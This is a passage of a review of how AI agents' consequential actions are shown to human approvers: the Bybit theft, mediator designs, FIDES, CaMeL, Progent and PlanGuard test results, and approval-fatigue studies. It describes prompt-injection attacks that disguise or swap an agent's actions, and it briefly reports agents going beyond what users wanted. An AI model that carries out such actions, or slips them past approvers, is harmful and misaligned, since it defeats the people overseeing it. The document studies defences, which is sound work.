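Digital signatures raised the same problem in the 1990s. A signature covers the data in a file, but the signer reads what software displays on a screen, and the software may show one contract while the signature covers another. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen gave the name "what you see is what you sign" to the requirement that the screen show exactly what the signature will cover.

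Some banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets use dedicated hardware to show the approver the real action. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's private key and often has its own display. The chip that holds the key sends the transaction details straight to that display, so malware on the owner's computer can't change what she reads there.

Weng applies the idea to agents and points out two differences. With a hardware wallet, the component that might be compromised is the computer it plugs into, but with an agent it is the one that normally writes the approver's summary. A payment is also fairly easy to describe, whereas an agent's action may be a command that an attacker has disguised or whose effect depends on other files. Trusted software has to work out what the command will do before describing it to the approver.

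### The Bybit theft

Even wallets can run into the second difficulty. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people for each transaction. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The transaction they signed gave attackers control of the reserve wallet, which the attackers then emptied. The FBI attributed the $1.5 billion theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when attackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance, as Schutters (2026) reports in *Binance hack is history’s biggest crypto heist and another warning sign*.

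*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose web interface Bybit used to prepare and sign transactions. They altered the interface to swap the request only when Bybit used this wallet, so they didn't need to steal the signers' keys. The interface worked normally for everyone else. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said two hours after the theft that all the signers had seen the correct address and transaction data on Safe's real website, but nobody had completed a forensic investigation by then. Rivas and colleagues also conclude that the web page showed the intended transfer, but they infer this from the altered code and have no record of the signers' screens.

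Requiring three signers didn't help much, because all three relied on the same interface, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated. Binding each signature to one exact request didn't help either, because the request they signed, which the network carried out, was different from the one shown on the web page.

A hardware wallet's own display is supposed to expose a swap like this one, but a signer could easily have missed it. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false requests would look on such a device and found that they differed mainly in long strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader. Some devices can't display this type of request at all, so the owner has to sign without seeing its contents. Bybit had also signed a genuine request of the same unusual type five weeks earlier, so a signer who noticed the type might still have approved it.

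The remedies suggested in the analysis include an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies, and a simpler wallet program that permits only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. The simpler program would have let the devices show each request in readable form. The same applies to agents, because software can fully describe "pay this account this amount" in one line, but not "run this program".

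### Four conditions for consent integrity

Weng breaks consent integrity into four conditions, which must hold for every consequential action. They rely on a mediator, a trusted program that sits between the agent and everything it can affect.

1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator writes the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. **Faithfulness.** The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going or whether the action destroys something permanently, even if the agent has disguised them.
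3. **Trusted path.** The description reaches the person, and the answer returns, over a channel the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. **Binding.** No other action can run under that approval.

Bybit's web page failed the first condition. A hardware wallet that displayed the real request as unreadable data would have met that condition but failed the second.

A separate device serves the third condition, but experiments have not yet shown how much it adds. When Kodathala and colleagues showed the same trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer instead of a phone, the results were identical in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let the approver grant standing permission for similar actions. But the researchers never tampered with the computer's display, the attack a second device is supposed to withstand. The result does show that a company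 without a second device can still gain a lot from building the screen properly.

#### How binding works

To bind an approval, the mediator first computes a fingerprint of the action,

h = H(A)

where A is a complete description of the tool call and H is a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short value that changes if any detail of A changes. The person's device signs h together with an identifier that works only once. If the agent later sends a different call under the same approval, the fingerprint won't match and the mediator refuses it.

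Dynamic linking shows the approver a payment's amount and payee. An agent's action usually has other details that matter, and the approver needs to see those too. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the payee and amount, although the approval covered every detail of the action. Their simulated approver, which sometimes overlooked differences, let through 20% of attacks with this screen and 6% with the full one. The shorter screen omitted an email's text and any extra recipients, either of which can make an action harmful.

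Binding adds little overhead and is well understood, yet many tools for building agents lack it. The same researchers were able to test binding in eight approval mechanisms from agent-building tools. Three ran exactly what the person had approved, and a fourth did so unless someone could alter its stored records. In the other four, the action could change after approval. Five mechanisms would also carry out one approved action twice under some conditions.

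Even perfect binding covers only the command, not its effects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that in 45% of runs of one coding test, an approved command had effects its text didn't mention, even with no attacker involved.

### Silent passes and excess prompts

No program can work out in advance what every possible action will do, so no mediator can fully meet the faithfulness condition. Weng therefore sets a weaker goal. The mediator may label an action "uninspectable" and ask the person about it, but it must never allow a silent bypass, in which a dangerous action runs with neither a description of the danger nor a warning.

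Weng built a prototype for coding agents, which act by running commands. It prompts the person if it finds a specific danger or can't tell what a command does, and lets everything else through. Weng tested it on two public catalogues written by others for other purposes. GTFOBins documents how attackers can misuse ordinary tools, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. tldr-pages supplied 28,798 examples of normal use.

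| What the prototype did | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompted because it couldn't inspect the command | 59.5% | 87.0% |

Both error rates depend on a list of trusted tools. Commands that use a listed tool can pass without a prompt if the prototype finds nothing dangerous in them, and all of the abuses that passed silently used listed tools. The prototype treats commands from any other tool as uninspectable, and this alone accounted for 83.4% of the normal commands. Adding a tool to the list stops the prompts for its ordinary uses, but also lets through any abuse of it that the prototype fails to recognise. With an empty list, nothing would pass silently, and the person would have to approve practically every command.

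Better analysis can improve results without changing the list. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise a few more kinds of dangerous behaviour, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But some of a command's effects depend on things not visible in it, and Weng argues that a mediator that inspects only the command can't avoid the trade-off.

The 10.0% figure overstates the danger. Of the 133 abuses that passed, 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files that would do harm only if a later command used them, and Weng intends the mediator to catch that command. The remaining 21 were plain misses.

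The prompts are less useful than the 90% detection rate suggests, because the prototype also prompted for 95.9% of normal commands. A prompt alone is therefore no evidence that anything is wrong. The "uninspectable" label was more common among normal commands than among abuses. Prompts that named a specific danger were about 3.4 times as common among abuses, so those are the ones worth a person's attention.

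These rates don't predict how often a developer would be interrupted. The catalogue of normal commands covers 6,503 tools and gives rarely used ones as much weight as everyday ones, while most people use a small set repeatedly. If that small set were on the trusted list, there would be far fewer prompts. Approval fatigue would still be a danger, since an agent may run hundreds of commands a day.

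Weng implemented the analysis, the description and the binding. In a small demonstration, the prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. Weng described but did not implement the trusted path and total mediation. Total mediation means that the agent can act only through the mediator. If the agent can bypass the mediator, nobody sees a description and there is nothing to bind. The tests involved no working agent or human approver, so they measure little beyond how well the prototype sorts commands.

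### The Verifiable Action Card

In September 2026, Irshad and colleagues described a design that applies consent integrity to web browsing, and they built it into a working browser. Their Verifiable Action Card is an approval screen that shows what a click will really do.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The attacker controls the page. It has a button labelled "Save draft", but clicking the button submits a transfer of 5,000 to the attacker. An ordinary confirmation takes its wording from the button and asks whether the agent may save the draft, which is just what the user requested. The card handles the same click with five components:

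1. **Provenance fencing** marks everything that came from the page as outside material and keeps it distinct from the user's typed instruction. Here the label "Save draft" counts as outside material. The model may ignore the marks, so the design doesn't rely on them alone.
2. **The action descriptor** is a record that the browser's own code makes just before the click. The code reads the form behind the button instead of its label, and finds a transfer, a recipient and an amount.
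3. **The card** displays that record in the browser's own interface, where the page can't draw. "Deny" is the default answer.
4. **The risk gate** applies fixed rules. It recognises that the click would commit the user to something, then looks for the recipient and amount in her instruction. She mentioned neither, so the gate marks the action as high risk. It would do the same if she had only asked for a summary and the agent tried to submit a form.
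5. **Execution binding** records the approved recipient and amount and checks them again as the request leaves the browser. If the page has changed either one in the meantime, the browser stops the request.

This binding covers less than a fingerprint of the whole action would. A page that changed a message's text after approval, but not its recipient, would pass the check. An agent that controls the whole screen can also reach the card, as it can any prompt in the browser's interface.

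#### What the tests found

The researchers tested the browser on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. The attack success rate below is the share of attack trials in which the harmful request reached the website's server.

| Condition | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
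| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

An ordinary confirmation interrupted the user about once per task and stopped very few attacks. The card stopped every attack and interrupted her slightly less often. The completion rate for legitimate tasks hardly changed, so most of the unfinished tasks were due to the agents' own limits.

These figures combine five models. The paper's abstract gives a success rate without any confirmation of 68% to 100%, depending on the model, while its introduction gives 80% to 100%. The results for individual models support the first range, because attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 68% of the time. The 100% rate is weak evidence because it comes from only seven trials. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b faced all 24 scenarios, so their rates of 68% and 83% are the best guide. The paper describes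 all five models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but Google has not released the weights for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The 0% is also somewhat uncertain. The five models completed 293 trials, and roughly 40 to 80 of these tested the card against an attack, depending on how the trials were divided among the conditions. With no successes in that many attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4% to 7% at the 95% confidence level.

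The larger uncertainty is how people would respond, because a program answered every confirmation. With the ordinary confirmation, the program refused only if the description contained an alarming word that wasn't in the user's task, but with the card, it refused every action marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the design flagged or blocked every attack, but a hurried person might still approve a flagged transfer. The 72% likewise depends on how readily the researchers made the program approve actions.

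The card blocked no legitimate task, but the choice of tasks made that likely. The card flags details the user didn't name, and in each task either there was no outside recipient or the user had named the recipient and amount herself. In the supplier example, the card would flag the account number whether or not it was genuine, so an approver who always refused flagged payments would never pay a new supplier this way.

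### Whether the card would work against video and sound

Trusted software writes the approval card from the action itself, without using the material that prompted it, so it shouldn't matter whether the attacker used a caption, the narrator's voice or an invisible change to the pixels. If a video makes the agent try to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, the card shows the stranger's address, and the user can refuse without knowing that the video contained an instruction.

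The test without provenance fencing gives some support for this, because the attack success rate stayed at 0%. Fencing is the component most closely tied to page text, and it would be hard to apply to a soundtrack that the model takes in directly. The gate needs only the user's instruction and the action.

Nobody has run the test with media, however. The agent in Irshad and colleagues' browser read the structure of each page, not pictures or sound, and they leave agents that work from screenshots to future work. How hard it will be to show the approver the real action depends on how the agent acts. An agent that watches a video and then calls a mail program has to state the recipient in the call, so software can copy it onto a card for the approver. An agent that works from screenshots may specify only a point on the screen to click. In a browser, trusted software can look up which button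 is at that point, even though the model never saw the page's code. In a desktop program or a remote session, there may be nothing to look up, so the approver would see only where the agent wants to click, not what the click would do.

The mediator could label such clicks uninspectable, but then the user would get a prompt for nearly everything the agent did. A more practical design would stop the agent from making payments by clicking and give it a payment tool whose calls include the account and the amount.

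The risk gate treats the user's instruction as trusted, and Irshad and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change what she typed. With a voice assistant, though, someone nearby may be able to add to her spoken instruction, as the tests on the Doubao phone showed. If the software treats everything the microphone picks up as the user's words, the gate would treat an attacker's account number as one she named, rate the payment as low risk and require only a light confirmation. The card would still show the number, but without a warning. An assistant could avoid this by treating spoken payment details as unconfirmed until the user has checked them on a screen.

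Some actions are also too complicated for a card. In the InkJect test, a card reading "publish these four files to the company website" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the hidden administrator login. To meet Weng's faithfulness condition, the card would have to mention the login, so trusted software would have to find it in the code.

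## Deciding what needs approval, and whether people judge it well

An approval screen that shows the real payment helps only if the payment is sent there and the approver reads it before accepting. Software therefore has to pick the right actions to send for approval, and the approver has to judge them well. These problems are linked because people tend to read each request less carefully as the number of requests grows.

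The simplest rule is that the agent asks the user before every consequential action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that under this rule, an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini finished only 24.3% of its AgentDojo tasks without interrupting the user. Under a more selective rule, the agent would ask only when outside material could have influenced the action.

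### Tracking where information came from

Narisetty and colleagues trace several recent defences back to a 1977 model by K. J. Biba. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and may not change anything more trusted. Under this rule, an agent that has read untrusted material may not authorise a consequential action unless someone endorses it through a trusted channel. Out-of-band verification can provide that endorsement. Saxton's home system applies a stricter version that allows no endorsement.

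This integrity rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. A supplier's video counts as untrusted because of who supplied it, whether it contains a spoken request, altered pixels or nothing harmful. In principle, the rule therefore covers sound and pictures as well as text, though the tests described below all used text.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, puts the rule into practice. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces inherits the restrictions on all of them. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Just before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. A consequential action must have a trusted origin, and private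 data may go only to people allowed to read it.

These checks, if applied directly, would stop an agent from doing much after it opened its first web page. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the main model. It stores each result under a name that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A second model, which has no tools, can read and summarise the contents. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's video, the second model writes it and the main model emails it to the colleague. An instruction in the video could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the main model send the user's invoices to a stranger.

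Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows the share of the user's tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
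|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some tasks were lost because the model had trouble with hidden data. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Others were lost by design. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rule forbids. The rule interferes most often in banking, where the right next step depends on the contents of retrieved data in 43.8% of tasks by Costa and colleagues' count, compared with 5.0% of office tasks.

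FIDES can relax the rule for very short answers. For example, if the second model outputs only yes or no for whether an email contains a meeting request, an attacker can do little through that answer. This doesn't help with the supplier's invoice, because a forged account number has the same format as a genuine one.

CaMeL, another 2025 design, separates the plan from the data more strictly. It plans the steps from the user's request alone, and a purpose-built interpreter carries them out. Each value has a tag recording where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks the tags of any value passed to a tool. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan can't change in response to tool results, whereas a FIDES agent may look at hidden data in exchange for limits on its later actions.

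According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Its developers also found that information can leak through how a program runs, for instance when an attacker triggers an error. CaMeL was tested with a newer model than FIDES, so we can't tell from their results which design has less overhead.

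Both designs depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that nearly all such systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, which is unsafe if someone tricks the user into pasting in outside text. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Endorsing the material or approving each action

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce the number of approvals. Its model is told which tools would need approval and can plan around them. The agent can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of outside material once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions.

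On o3-mini, the agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Prudentia finished 59.1% of tasks on o3-mini without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

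In a test on copies of Reddit and GitLab, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading what other users wrote. The researchers could also mark users' posts as untrusted and the site's own buttons as trusted. A screenshot mixes the two in one image, so an agent that works from screenshots would probably have to treat the whole image as untrusted.

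Endorsement is riskier for media than for plain text. Once the user endorses an email, the agent can act on everything in it, so she has to notice any injection herself. She can read a short email in full, but she can't hear an inaudible instruction in a video. If she watched the supplier's video to the end and endorsed it, the agent would also trust any instruction hidden in it. Approving individual actions is safer because the recipient and amount appear on her screen however the instruction reached the agent. She could also endorse a single detail, such as the account number, once she has checked it with the supplier.

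### Limiting tool calls to the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses rules to list the tool calls a task needs, including permitted details such as the recipient of a message, and blocks any other call. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material, and proposes changes as the work proceeds. The software doesn't track where data came from.

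If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow, a change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow anything the old rules blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, compares the two sets of rules. In the supplier example, the first rules might allow payment only to the account on file. Paying the account shown in the video would require a wider rule, so the request would go to the approver.

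In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules needed approval. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the user's tasks, even though the researchers automatically approved every change to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone reduced the share to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding what the task required before the agent read anything hostile.

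No attack succeeded with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed an approver with strong security awareness who would never allow money transfers to just anyone, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary users. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which to trust.

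*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules, and describes hand-written rules as error-prone. Progent's approval step can catch a loosened rule, but only if the approver recognises it.

#### The independent test

In the June 2026 test by Narisetty and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. The researchers averaged the results of three runs. Their adaptive attack presented the hostile action as a routine, authorised step to get the rule-writing model to permit it. In the table, the attack columns show the share of test scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the task columns show the share of the user's tasks completed under the standard attack.

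| Suite | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The attacks on the office suite failed even without a defence, so that suite can't be used to measure Progent's security. Each suite included only eight user tasks, and the researchers left out the travel suite because the model got stuck in long loops. They also suspect that their adaptive attack was weak, because making the hostile action sound routine probably made the agent less likely to carry it out. They didn't try automatically optimised attacks or attacks that use only actions the task already permits. The test is encouraging but far from conclusive,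 given that adaptive attacks broke most of twelve earlier defences.

Progent also had larger drawbacks here than in tests by its developers, Shi and colleagues. The agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each one. The small model may have written poor rules, whereas the developers used GPT-4o to write them.

Progent doesn't cover agents that click on a graphical interface. Shi and colleagues suggest restricting clicks to certain applications or regions, but leave this for future work. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that stay within what the task allows, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid ones.

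### Comparing actions with an earlier plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses the user's request differently. A separate planner sees only the request and the list of tools, and writes down the actions it expects. PlanGuard then compares each of the agent's tool calls with that plan. It allows exact matches and blocks calls to tools that aren't in the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the details of the call differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

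On 1,054 test cases, PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences in wording. Adding the language model's review reduced these false alarms to about 1% and 3%. The 72.8% starting point is artificially high because Gong and Deng instructed the agent to obey commands in tool results, so that they could test the defence without the model's own resistance to attacks affecting the results.

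The review is the weaker part of the design. It considers the agent's stated reasons, which an injection may have shaped, and Kodathala and colleagues found that such explanations can mislead an approver. The review would also decide the supplier's payment, because the planner could expect the payment but couldn't know an account number that appears only in the video. The reviewer is a language model that has no way of finding out who owns the account. A safer version would send mismatched payment details to a person, with instructions to call the supplier.

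### How people respond to approval requests

No attack could succeed in Kolluri and colleagues' AgentDojo comparison, partly because they assumed that a person would stop any harmful action the rules sent for approval. Evidence from real approvers gives that assumption little support.

According to Irshad and colleagues, research on security warnings has long found that people ignore warnings they have grown used to or don't understand, and respond better to clear and specific ones. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary, cites experiments by Norman Mackworth from 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour. It also cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while people without the aid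 missed 3%. None of these experiments used approval requests, but someone approving an agent's actions also watches for rare problems and relies on a machine that is usually right.

The most direct test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

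The auto mode classifier allowed only 116 of the same commands, and the testers refused six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A human check adds very little if the person mostly refuses commands the software already blocks.

These testers may have been less careful than someone approving a payment from their own account, because they knew they were in a study and had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from those with shorter sessions, so repetition may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it was making the classifier its default at the time. Still, the refusal rate is so low that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't make it good.

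#### Habits in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so these rejections don't show that people would spot an attack in a plan.

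Many users avoid the prompts. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reports being told that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode instead of approving each action.

An Anthropic study from February 2026 looked at how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users tended to step in when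 something looked unusual.

Growing trust may not explain all of the increase. Claude Code originally asked about every action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, notes that some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves. Watching and interrupting can work well for code, where people can undo most mistakes, but it works badly for payments, where the money may be gone before anyone notices.

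*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

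The researchers think habituation is the best explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which could also explain the drop in comments. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because reviewers had more work rather than because they spent longer on each submission. The study therefore shows that approval became more common, but not that reviewers made more mistakes.

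### When the user believed the same video

Checking a request carefully doesn't help an approver who has already been misled. Suppose the user watches the supplier's video before her agent proposes the payment. The narrator announces the change of bank, so the new account number on her phone is the one she expects. Comparing every digit only makes her more confident. The agent's summary could mislead her in the same way if she read that instead. Victims of authorised payment fraud approve accurate requests for much the same reason.

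An approver is more useful against a hidden instruction than against an open lie that she and the agent both believe, provided the request on her phone shows what the action will do. Hiding the instruction helps an attacker get past someone who checks the video, but it also means the approver has heard nothing that explains the request.

A simple calculation separates her attention from her knowledge. Let s be the share of harmful requests that rest on a falsehood the approver believes. If she refuses a share c₁ of the other harmful requests and a share c₂ of these, her overall refusal rate is

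c = (1 − s)c₁ + s·c₂

Suppose, for illustration, that half of harmful requests rest on such a falsehood, and that she refuses 5% of those and 95% of the rest. She then refuses 50% overall. If perfect attention let her refuse all of the other half, that rate would rise only to 52.5%. If instead a call to the supplier let her refuse 95% of the requests she would otherwise have believed, it would rise to 95%.

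Real values for s and c₂ are unknown. Anthropic's testers and the code reviewers judged commands and code without first seeing a misleading video that their agent had also processed.

### How much harm gets through

The choice of actions and the quality of judgement can now go into one formula. Let r be the rate of harmful actions among an agent's requests, g the share of harmful actions that the rules send for approval, and c the share of those that the approver refuses. If each harmful action does one unit of harm, the expected harm per request is

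r[g(1 − c) + (1 − g)]

The first part covers harmful actions that the approver wrongly accepts, and the second covers those that never reach the approver. The expression simplifies to r(1 − gc).

With illustrative values of g = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the harm is 0.55r. Raising c to 0.95 cuts it to 0.145r, of which 0.1r comes from actions that the rules never sent for approval and 0.045r from the approver's mistakes. At that point, it is more useful to find the actions the rules miss, such as edits to a supplier's bank details, than to improve the approver further.

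With the refusal rate from Anthropic's study, c = 0.136, the harm would be 0.88r. Sending the last tenth of harmful actions for approval would reduce it only to about 0.86r, so better judgement by the people approving actions, or blocking harmful actions outright, would reduce harm far more.

Raising g can also lower c, because a broader rule usually sends more harmless requests too. Suppose one rule sends every action for approval, and the approver refuses 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. Suppose a second rule sends so few that the approver still refuses 17% of the harmful ones, the rate seen early in a session. The second rule would stop more harm if it sent at least 30% of harmful actions for approval, assuming that the number of prompts caused the decline among the testers. Weng's prototype flagged 87.0% of normal commands merely because it couldn't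 inspect them, which illustrates how a cautious rule can overload an approver.

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests by blocking actions the task never needs and asking only when untrusted material supplied an important detail of a consequential action. They can also use a classifier to choose which actions need approval. In Anthropic's tests, the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. If such a classifier chose what to send for approval, g would be 0.83 for actions of this kind, and the approver would see very few harmless requests. Injections that fit the user's task could be harder to detect, so a payment to a new account should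 go to the approver regardless of the classifier's output.
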